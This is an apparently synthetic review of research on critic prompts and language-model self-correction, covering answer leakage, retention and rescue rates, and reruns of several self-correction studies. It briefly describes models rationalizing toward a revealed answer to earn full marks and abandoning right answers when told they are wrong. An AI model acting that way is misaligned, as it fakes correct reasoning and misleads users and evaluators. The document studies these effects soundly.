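# Critic prompts that ask for checking and critic prompts that reveal the answer: their effect on whether language models correct their own reasoning

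## What a critic prompt can reveal, and what counts as genuine correction

Large language models often get a reasoning problem wrong at the first attempt. A common remedy is to send the attempt back with a comment and ask the model to try again. The model that writes and revises the solution is the Generator, and the model that comments on it is the Critic, which may be just a second call to the same model. The Critic's prompt may only ask for a check, or it may contain the correct answer. The Generator may end up right in both cases, but the two successes are evidence of quite different abilities, and a model trained on the resulting text may learn different things from them.

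Take a small problem. A coat costs $80. A shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? Suppose the Generator writes this:

> Step 1: 25% of $80 is $20, so the price rises to $100. Step 2: the cut is also 25%, which is $20 again, so the price falls to $80. Answer: $80.

The right answer is $75, because the second 25% applies to $100. Here are six ways of sending the same solution back.

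| What the prompt contains | Example wording | What remains for the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| A request to check | "Check this solution and fix any mistakes." | Decide whether anything is wrong, find it, understand it, redo the work |
| A verdict | "This solution is wrong. Try again." | Find the error, understand it, redo the work |
| The location of the error | "The mistake is in step 2." | Understand what is wrong with step 2, redo the work |
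| An explanation of the error | "Step 2 takes 25% of the old price, not of the raised price." | Take 25% of $100 and subtract it |
| A reference solution | "80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75." | Compare the two solutions, or just copy |
| The final answer | "The correct answer is $75." | Write something that ends in $75 |

A *verification-style prompt* is a request to check a solution that doesn't indicate whether the solution is right. A *verdict prompt* indicates only whether the solution is right or wrong. An *answer-revealing prompt* includes the reference solution or the final answer.

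The bare final answer is at the bottom of the table, even though it contains less mathematics than the reference solution, because most benchmarks grade only the last number. Revealing "$75" therefore gives the Generator all it needs for full marks without explaining why the answer is right. The Generator could reply that 25% of $80 is $25 and that 100 − 25 = 75, and it would get full marks despite the false first step. Reasoning written to reach an answer already known is called *rationalization*.

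*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reports an early experiment along such a scale. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each wrong answer, the model saw its attempt beside the correct answer and wrote notes for a second try: keywords, general advice, an explanation of the error, ordered instructions, or a step-by-step solution. In a further condition, Retry, the model was told only that its first answer was wrong. More informative notes helped more. A find-and-replace step deleted the answer's letter and wording from the notes before the second try, but Renze and Guven acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions still pointed towards the answer, because a model that knew it had written them. This is *answer leakage*, in which the answer, or text shaped by knowing it, gets into a critique that is meant to work without it.

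The ranking of the notes is more informative than the main finding that every kind of note improved accuracy. Only wrong answers got a second try, so accuracy could not fall, and random guessing would also have raised it.

### When a verdict is already the answer

How much the verdict "wrong" reveals depends on the question and on what the model has already excluded. On the coat problem, it rules out $80 and leaves every other price open. On a yes/no question, it reveals the answer, so a model that said yes can switch to no without understanding the question. On a five-option question, it removes one option and raises the chance of a correct blind guess from one in five to one in four. But if the model had already narrowed the five options to two, the same verdict reveals the answer.

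A verdict prompt needs a guessing baseline, and Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 answered 709 four-option mathematics questions, and after each wrong answer the prompt began "Your previous answer is incorrect." A model that rules out its first choice and guesses at random among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, and GPT-4o 33.4%, which is about the same as guessing. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about 17%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the one bit of information in the verdict is often too little to change a wrong answer that the model gave with high confidence.

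### Why withhold the answer, and why not

In ordinary use, nobody has the answer to give the model, since a customer who already knew that the coat costs $75 would have no reason to ask. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), therefore classifies any method whose feedback uses the true answers as unrealistic. Its checklist for future experiments rules out such information, including *oracle labels*, which mark responses right or wrong using an answer key. When a model revises its response without outside information about whether it was correct, this is called *intrinsic self-correction*, and it often fails.

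Researchers keep studying critique without the answer key because of how they want to use critics. *CRITICBENCH*, a benchmark of critique and correction (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), lists evaluation, feedback and self-improvement as uses. In each, a critic is most useful when people cannot easily check the work themselves, as with a long proof or a large change to a program, and a critic that needs the answer key helps least in those cases.

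Still, there is a good case for richer feedback during training, when, unlike in deployment, many problems come with answers. Showing those answers to a critic takes almost no effort, whereas good critiques are hard to produce. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable, and that producing reliable feedback is the bottleneck. Many of the methods they reviewed for teaching models to write feedback used more than 100,000 training examples.

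A reference solution may also let a critic comment usefully on problems it cannot solve, because comparing a wrong derivation with a right one is usually easier than finding the right one. Without a reference solution, the hardest problems may yield almost no usable critiques, and the training data then narrows towards problems the model could already solve.

People learn from worked answers too. One student reads the solution to an exercise at the back of the book and then does the next exercise alone, while another copies the solution's last line. Their work on the first exercise may look the same.

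### Three tests of genuine correction

*Genuine correction* means a model turns a wrong solution into a right one by finding the error and deriving the result again, without being given the answer. A right final answer is weak evidence of this, so three tests are needed.

**Genuine correction happens without the answer.** A critic prompt fails this test if it gives a reference solution or the final answer. It also fails if it tells the model whether its answer to a yes/no question is right, because that reveals the answer. If the prompt locates or explains an error, the model still has some work to do, but it hasn't found the error itself.

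**Genuine correction does better than solving the problem again.** Any second attempt will correct some wrong answers by luck. If a critique and a revision take two extra calls to the model, the fair comparison is with a majority vote over three independent attempts. Kamoi and colleagues say that any claim that self-correction is better than other methods requires a comparison with strong baselines that use similar compute, and they note that many studies skip it.

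When Tao and colleagues asked five models to review their answers without saying whether they were correct, four showed no significant improvement over fresh generation on the four-option questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse. The models still changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they detected some of their errors, but their new answers were not correct often enough to raise accuracy.

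Seeing a wrong solution can even make a model less accurate than starting from scratch. GPT-3.5 averaged 62.7% across the CRITICBENCH tasks when it solved the problems itself. Lin and colleagues then had it revise solutions that various models had written, using oracle labels to keep every solution that was already right, and the final score was 61.2%.

**A model trained on it does better on new problems, without a hint.** Three kinds of training are relevant to this test. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model to make it more likely to reproduce a set of example texts. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own attempts and adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, for instance for matching the answer key. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate either a teacher model's finished text or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. All three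 can use an answer key during training, but the trained model won't have the key afterwards.

A critic that has seen the answer, $75, might write, "The result should be $75, so step 2 must be off." This comment is *answer-conditioned*. To write an *answer-blind* comment, the critic would have to find the error by reading step 2. A student that learns to write answer-conditioned comments will not have the answer when it is in use, and may well invent one. This prediction could be false, because answer-conditioned comments may still teach the student where errors tend to lie. The student would then pass the third test even though its training data failed the first. Experiments would have to establish whether and when this happens.

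### The accounting of a revision

A single figure for accuracy after revision hides two opposite movements. Some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong. The *retention rate* is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after revision. The *rescue rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after revision. Every correct final answer comes from one group or the other, so

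accuracy after = accuracy before × retention rate + (1 − accuracy before) × rescue rate.

This is bookkeeping and holds for any data whatever. Write *a* for the accuracy before, *r* for retention and *s* for rescue. Revision helps when *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s* is greater than *a*. Subtract *ar* from both sides and divide by 1 − *a*, and the break-even condition appears:

*s* > (*a* / (1 − *a*)) × (1 − *r*).

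The factor in front is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model spoils 5% of its right answers on a set of 1,000 problems. At 50% starting accuracy, it spoils 25 of 500 right answers, so it must rescue more than 5% of the 500 wrong ones to improve. At 90%, it spoils 45 of 900 and must rescue more than 45% of the 100 wrong ones. If a model at 90% spoils more than one right answer in nine, its accuracy falls even if it rescues every wrong answer. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the same condition and notes how steeply the factor rises, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%.

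*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into "confidence", the capacity to keep correct answers, and "critique", the capacity to correct wrong ones. Its Confidence Level is the probability that the model answers correctly after revision given that it answered correctly before, and its Critique Score is the same probability given that it answered wrongly before. These are the retention and rescue rates, which Yang and colleagues estimate from the model's answer probabilities rather than from one pass through the questions. "Confidence" here describes only behaviour; a model that repeats an answer may or may not assign it a high probability.

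On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after revision. It kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers, 96.8%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. With so few wrong answers to begin with, it had to correct about 47% of them to maintain its accuracy, and it corrected only 23.9%.

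The wording of the prompt affects both rates, usually in opposite directions. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a prompt that urged it to look for errors, its average rescue rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but retention fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. Counting only the rescues would make this prompt look better because it would miss the drop in retention.

Setting accuracy before and after revision equal in the identity gives a resting point of *s* / (1 − *r* + *s*), where revision leaves accuracy unchanged. With 95% retention (*r*) and 20% rescue (*s*), the resting point is 80%, so revision helps a model that starts below 80% and hurts one that starts above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy converges to this point over repeated rounds if the two rates stay constant. With perfect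 retention, the resting point is 100% for any rescue rate above zero. An oracle label ensures perfect retention because it tells the system which answers to leave alone. A model that has unlimited retries and is correctly told after each failure that it is wrong will eventually reach the answer by trial and error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two cases in which a model rescued 35.0% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% accuracy on the yes/no reading questions of the BoolQ benchmark and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell because it spoiled 159 answers and rescued 122. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K, yet it gained 25.5 points because it started at 17.4% and so had few right answers to lose.

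That 17.4% is oddly low, though, given that the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in the 2024 measurements. Zhang follows the normal practice of counting an answer as wrong if the scoring program cannot read it, so some of the 381 rescues may be answers that only became readable. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) examined this problem directly, mostly in small models, by separating cases in which the scorer could read both answers from cases in which it could read only one. Across 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability accounted for more of the accuracy shift than changes in content did. Chen, Qu and Wang also forced readable answers out of reasoning the models had already written, which closed a median 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect on content. A rescue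 rate is therefore an upper estimate of repaired reasoning unless someone has also checked the format.

The retention and rescue rates can also show when the training data, rather than any single prompt, reveals the answer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on BoolQ with examples that always began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. No prompt indicated that the first answer was wrong, but the selection of examples did. After training, the model rescued 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones, because it had learned to swap yes and no. Revision lowered its accuracy from 58.8% to 41.5%. When the training examples mixed right and wrong starting answers, so that the model had to tell them apart, retention was 83.7%, rescue was 57.8%, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0%.

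## Asking a model to check its answer, with and without the answer key

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could correct their own reasoning when asked to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran two of these methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the improvement depended on the answer key. The models they tested are now old, but later experiments still use their procedure and prompts, and the same flaw can affect an experiment on any model.

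The model answers a question, then reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the question again with the feedback in its context. Each step uses a separate prompt, so one round of correction takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five.

### The answer key as a stopping rule

Kim et al. and Shinn et al. had earlier modified this procedure by comparing each answer with the key, or oracle label, and stopping as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore reviews only wrong answers and cannot spoil a right one, though it appears to be working alone because the prompts never mention the key.

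The stopping rule also changes what the feedback prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," reveals. Under the rule, the model receives this prompt only when its answer is wrong, so the prompt always correctly signals an error. Without the rule, the model receives it after every answer, and the prompt is misleading whenever the answer was right, which is three times in four for a model with 75% accuracy.

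Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They gave GPT-4 only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA to save money. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

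| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

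With the key, accuracy rose in all six rows. Without it, accuracy rose in none.

The largest gain with the key, 13.9 points for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, looks much less impressive beside a guesser. Keep the stopping rule, but replace the model's revisions with blind guesses among the options not yet tried. GPT-3.5 starts with 24.2% of its answers wrong. The first guess is among four remaining options, so it corrects a quarter of them, or 6.05 points. That leaves 18.15% wrong and three options for each, so the second guess corrects a third of them, which is 6.05 points again. The arithmetic is

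75.8 + 24.2/4 + 18.15/3 = 75.8 + 6.05 + 6.05 = 87.9.

After four guesses, the guesser would score 100%. Elimination alone would produce 12.1 of the 13.9 points, and the remaining 1.8 points are about 22 of the 1,221 questions. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, below the guesser's 91.0%. It corrected 7 of its 36 wrong answers, whereas a guesser would be expected to correct 18.

The 89.7% is no evidence that GPT-3.5 reasoned its way to the new answers, because a procedure with no reasoning would have scored almost as well. GPT-3.5 may still have reached many of them by reasoning.

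The guessing comparison doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the answer can be any number and a blind guess would almost never be right, so the natural comparison is with fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues measured these on a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5, which scored 76.7% with one attempt, 82.5% with a majority vote over three and 85.3% with a vote over six. The 84.3% that GPT-3.5 reached with the key is therefore roughly what a majority vote over a few attempts would give without it.

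In the same comparison, having several copies of a model criticise each other's answers scored lower than a simple vote. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Task instructions that arrive only with the feedback

Even without the answer key, an experiment can overstate how well a model corrects itself. If the first prompt leaves out part of the task and the feedback prompt supplies it, the second answer will probably be better, but only because the model now has the full instructions.

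Huang and colleagues found that a feedback prompt in Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, revealed a requirement missing from the first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and the score was the share of those words that appeared in it. The first prompt did not state that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt included a question about which words were missing. In the original experiment, the score rose from 44.0% to 67.0% over seven calls to the model.

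When Huang and colleagues reran the original Self-Refine prompts on GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then wrote a first prompt that asked for a paragraph including "*ALL*" of the words. Coverage was 81.8% after a single call, and applying Self-Refine to those paragraphs lowered it to 75.1%. The original gain had come from using extra calls to supply an instruction that was missing from the first prompt.

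Kamoi and colleagues argue in their survey that, to show a model can correct itself, an experiment must start from the best first answer the model could have given with the same information. They call such a design fair, and one that starts from a weaker answer unfair. Searching the web only during correction is unfair, because the search could have improved the first answer too. Running code through an interpreter can be fair, because the program has to exist before anyone can run it. An unfair design may still show that a system's final answers are good, but it cannot show that the model improved on its own best effort.

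Kamoi and colleagues reviewed studies published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables self-correction in general tasks. They made an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that a model can check one at a time, and they found that fine-tuning on large amounts of data could also work.

### How much of the damage came from the wording

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% when it was asked to find problems with its answers. It must have abandoned about half of its right answers, even if it corrected none of its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this benchmark often sound relevant, so a model asked to find a problem has a plausible alternative to switch to. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. When asked to find problems,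 it argued that fencing swords are usually blunt and changed its answer to "competition".

The pressure also led GPT-3.5 to change a correct answer to an arithmetic problem. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first answered $75, then wrongly identified a mistake and changed its answer to $37.50.

Huang and colleagues also tested other wordings. In one prompt, they asked GPT-3.5 to "determine whether it's correct" and to look for problems only if it was wrong. Another was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After one round on GSM8K, accuracy was 75.5% and 75.4% with these prompts, compared with 75.1% for the original wording and 75.9% for the first answers. These differences are too small to rank the prompts, since the standard deviation of a single attempt, measured over nine runs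 of the earlier GPT-3.5, was 0.91 points.

Still, GSM8K was a poor test of whether wording matters, because the original prompt had lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by less than a point there, compared with 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, tested prompt wording on both benchmarks. They argue that self-correction returns when prompts are neutral and the temperature is zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

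A short derivation in their paper explains why pressure to change an answer lowers accuracy. Suppose a model gets a share λ of its answers right on questions with *k* options, and a prompt makes it switch a random share *h* of all its answers. The model loses *h*λ in accuracy by abandoning right answers and gains only *h*(1 − λ)/(*k* − 1), because a random switch away from a wrong answer has a 1 in *k* − 1 chance of landing on the right one. The loss exceeds the gain whenever λ is greater than 1/*k*, that is, whenever the model does better than random guessing. At 76% accuracy on five-option questions, switching 10% of the answers loses 7.6 percentage points and gains 0.6.

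That explains the damage, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement once the pressure is gone. Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that a neutral prompt changes nothing. They argue separately that a review can improve answers because it adds written reasoning before the final answer, much as a request to work step by step does, and a model often answers better with such reasoning in its context.

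Liu and colleagues tried three sets of prompts on four models and six benchmarks at zero temperature. The first set used the "find problems" wording. The second began "Do you think the question and answer pair above is correct?" and, if the model thought it was not, asked where the logic failed. The third asked the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer" and then to answer the original question. They regard only the third as neutral, because even the words "correct" and "incorrect" might sway a model.

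| Model and benchmark | First answer | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.92 | 66.34 | 72.56 | 76.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.11 | 73.55 | 82.80 | 84.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonSenseQA | 75.18 | 62.65 | 73.30 | 75.27 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonSenseQA | 66.01 | 66.83 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 77.63 | 78.24 | 78.17 | 77.94 |
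| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 94.50 | 89.50 | 92.00 | 95.00 |

For three of the four models, changing only the wording moved the CommonSenseQA result by 10 to 13 points. So Liu and colleagues are right that much of the reported damage came from a leading question, and that a "find problems" prompt is a poor test of whether a model can check its work.

The evidence for improvement is much weaker. On CommonSenseQA, the neutral prompt led GPT-3.5 to correct 12 wrong answers and change 11 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of one question in 1,221. It left 1,181 answers unchanged. On GSM8K, the same prompt corrected 4 answers and spoiled none, while the "find problems" prompt corrected 17 and spoiled 9, so the supposedly biased prompt scored higher. The neutral wording protects right answers mostly by leading the model to change very few answers of any kind.

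Across all the questions, the neutral prompts raised the four models' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues report these gains as statistically significant, but they are uneven across benchmarks. For GPT-3.5, the percentages work out to roughly 38 more right answers in about 3,500 questions, and roughly 27 of those came from two small benchmarks, HotpotQA and a set of questions about whether a sporting event is plausible.

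On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5's score rose from 31% to 47%. HotpotQA answers are short phrases, which Huang and colleagues scored by exact match with the answer key. If Liu and colleagues did the same, some of the increase may come from wording that matches the key more closely, with no change in the reasoning.

The gains that Liu and colleagues report for the Qwen 2.5 family of models are similarly doubtful. The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, and they suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. But the 3-billion-parameter model started at 85.2%. It's hard to see why a much larger model from the same family would start more than 10 points lower on grade-school arithmetic, unless the scoring program failed to read many of its first answers. Even the "find problems" prompt raised the larger model's score to 86.2%. Unreadable answers, which Chen,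 Qu and Wang found in other experiments, would produce this pattern.

Temperature affected accuracy less than the prompt's wording did. With the neutral prompt, raising the temperature from zero to one turned GPT-3.5's gain of 0.08 points on CommonSenseQA into a loss of 1.89. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points at zero and 8.8 at one. Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss at a temperature of one, 37.7 points, which left accuracy at 38.1%, so the prompt does not consistently cause a drop that large. Liu and colleagues list a later release of GPT-3.5 among their models, which may explain the difference.

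At zero temperature, revision raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 81.0% to 84.5% on a sample of 200 questions, correcting seven answers and spoiling none. But at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers were 84.5% to 86.5% correct, and revision changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The gain at zero temperature therefore only brought an unusually weak set of first answers up to the model's normal level. Answering again from scratch might have done the same. The tables compare the revised answers with the first answers, not with a vote among answers from the same number of calls.

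### Tasks that a program can check

Checking a solution to a word problem usually requires the answer key, but some other problems can be checked easily and with certainty without one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, used four such tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share one. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with its familiar vocabulary disguised.

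GPT-4 wrote a solution, then checked it in a separate call. If it accepted the solution, the procedure stopped. Otherwise, it tried again, given all its earlier attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program checked the solution and returned either only a verdict or a description of the first error. In the last variant, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered the original prompt up to 15 times, and the program accepted any correct solution. Each figure is the percentage of the 100 problems that GPT-4 solved.

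| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program gives a verdict | Program describes first error | 15 fresh attempts, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions and then had to replace them. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans.

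Overall accuracy overstated how well GPT-4 could check solutions, because most of the test solutions were wrong. Rejecting every solution would have been right 79.4% of the time on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was right 79.6% of the time, and 76.4% of the time on graph colouring, where GPT-4 was right only 72.4% of the time.

The written criticisms were also unreliable. GPT-4 cited connections that did not exist in the graph and misjudged whether a planned move was allowed. In Game of 24, it was given expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes rejected an expression it had evaluated correctly.

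Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 rejected only 15.5% of the correct plans there, and checking its own work raised its score from 40% to 55%. A majority vote over 15 attempts reached only 42%, although voting is a weak comparison on tasks with more than one correct plan, because the correct answers can split the vote. The gain is evidence that a model can sometimes improve its answers by checking them. But GPT-4's score fell to zero on the same planning problem in disguised language, so the ability seems to depend heavily on familiar wording.

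Using the program instead of GPT-4 to check answers raised every score. Like the oracle label in the 2023 experiments, the program protects right answers and keeps the model trying, but it needs no answer key, so it can be used in practice. Huang and colleagues make the same point about code that can be run against tests.

Even so, most of the improvement came from having many tries and a reliable way to recognise success. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback, and in Game of 24 they achieved most of the same gain. In Blocksworld, describing the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when the model was told only whether its answer was correct and 68% for fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback matters little is therefore broader than their Blocksworld figures support.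 Accurate feedback can help a model that understands the problem well enough to use it.

### CorrectBench and models that already reason at length

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests 11 correction methods on stronger models than earlier studies could use. It draws about 100 questions from each of seven datasets covering everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the models, most methods raised accuracy on most datasets, especially the harder ones.

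The two methods that Huang and colleagues had rerun had little of this success. RCI, from Kim and colleagues, gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion, from Shinn and colleagues, lost 18.8 and 16.1 points, respectively, without external tools. With tools, it gained on all six datasets Tie and colleagues tried it on.

Self-Refine did much better, gaining 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems. But the first prompt matters here too, since asking the models to reason step by step, with no correction afterwards, gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, about as much as Self-Refine. That instruction doesn't explain the gains everywhere, because it lowered accuracy on five of the seven datasets, including MATH.

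On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues used that format, their baseline was worse than guessing, and some of the gain may reflect baseline answers that the scoring missed or the models failed to give. The size of the reported gains is also uncertain. For another method, Chain-of-Verification, which has a model write and answer its own checking questions, the gain on GPQA is 23.2 points in the text but 18.9 in the results table.

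CorrectBench also included reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length and often check their own steps before answering, so asking them to check might be redundant. Tie and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its training drew on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. It stayed close to its baseline on most datasets, which they attribute to its built-in checking. High initial accuracy could also explain this result, because it would leave few wrong answers to correct.

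QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved considerably on most of the datasets, so whether a model is a reasoning model does not by itself predict the outcome. But DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four models for which Tao and colleagues found no significant gain from reviewing an answer compared with making a fresh attempt.

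## Telling a model that it is wrong, and telling it whose error it is

A verdict prompt states that an answer is wrong, whereas a "find problems" prompt only implies it. If the verdict is always true, it is hard to know whether a model changed its answer because it found a mistake or because it was told there was one. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* by telling a model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They had trained the model to predict the products of chemical reactions.

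### A verdict that takes no account of the answer

The model reads the starting molecules of a reaction in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters (ethanol is CCO), and writes the main product in the same notation. An answer is right only if it is exactly the molecule on record, so telling the model that it is wrong rules out only one of countless possible molecules.

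Aneesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that initially predicted only 1.2% of reaction products correctly, in three stages. First, they had a much larger model, Kimi K3, explain 40,000 reactions, gave it the recorded products to work from, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the explanations. Next, they had Qwen3-8B attempt each reaction eight times and trained it on its correct attempts. Finally, they paired correct attempts with similar wrong ones and used direct preference optimization, which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. On 5,000 test reactions, the model's first answers were correct 28.7% of the time after the first stage, 38.9% after the second and 41.6% after the third.

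They then returned each first answer with one of five messages. One neutrally asked the model to review its work and keep or change the answer. Another asked for a double-check because "there may be an issue with it." The other three began "Your answer above is incorrect," "An evaluator marked the answer above as incorrect" and "Your answer above is correct." For comparison, the model also answered each question again from scratch. These are the percentages after the third stage of training:

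| What the model received | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers rescued | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question, for a fresh attempt | 25.1 | 17.4 | 41.3 |
| Neutral review | 3.6 | 1.8 | 41.2 |
| Mild doubt | 11.7 | 3.9 | 39.0 |
| "Your answer above is incorrect" | 32.3 | 6.4 | 31.9 |
| "An evaluator marked the answer above as incorrect" | 30.1 | 5.8 | 32.5 |
| "Your answer above is correct" | 2.6 | 1.7 | 41.5 |

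The last column follows from the other two by the accounting identity. When the message was "incorrect," the model kept 67.7% of its right answers, so

accuracy after = 0.416 × 0.677 + 0.584 × 0.064 = 0.282 + 0.037 = 0.319.

Out of 5,000 reactions, the model lost about 672 right answers and corrected about 187 wrong ones. To break even, it would have had to correct 23% of its wrong answers.

The pattern was similar at the earlier stages. The model abandoned 31.0% of its right answers after the first stage and 21.5% after the second, and it corrected about 6% of its wrong ones each time. Compared with a neutral review, the message "incorrect" lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third. Preference optimization may have made the model easier to sway, but Aneesh and colleagues trained it only once, so another run might show a smaller increase.

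"Correct" was the only message that led to higher accuracy than the neutral review, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. But accuracy after the third stage was still 41.5%, no higher than the 41.6% of the first answers. The message only stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore all of these messages because they contain no information about the reaction. That seems too strict. A model that is wrong 58% of the time has good reason to listen when someone who is usually right says it is wrong, and nothing available to this model indicated that the verdicts were unreliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer under pushback that adds no information from correcting a wrong answer when relevant evidence arrives. A bare verdict falls between the two, since it contains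 no information about the reaction but may still be good evidence of whether the answer is right.

The low rescue rate is harder to explain, because the model was correctly told that each wrong answer was wrong. An experimenter who used an answer key to send the message "incorrect" only after wrong answers would have seen accuracy rise from 41.6% to 45.3%, and might have reported successful self-correction. But a fresh attempt at the same questions, with no mention of the first answer, would have raised accuracy to 51.8%.

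### Compliance, a fresh attempt or a located error

A model that is told its answer is wrong might change it out of *compliance*, simply because someone rejected it. It might instead solve the problem again from scratch, or find the error and fix it. These three explanations predict different numerical results.

When the model solved each problem again from scratch, it abandoned about 25% of its right answers and corrected about 17% of its wrong ones. After the third stage, it abandoned more of its right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones than that. If it had been locating errors, it would have kept most of its right answers, which contained no error to find, and corrected more of its wrong ones than it did from scratch.

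Compliance fits the results much better. Suppose the model replaces 32.3% of its answers, right and wrong alike, with different ones, so that every right answer it drops becomes wrong. If its replacements for wrong answers are about as good as fresh attempts, it corrects 0.323 × 17.4% = 5.6% of its wrong answers, close to the actual 6.4%. The same calculation gives 5.3% after the first stage and 3.8% after the second, where the actual rates were 6.3% and 6.0%. A model that found no errors at all could therefore have produced most of these corrections.

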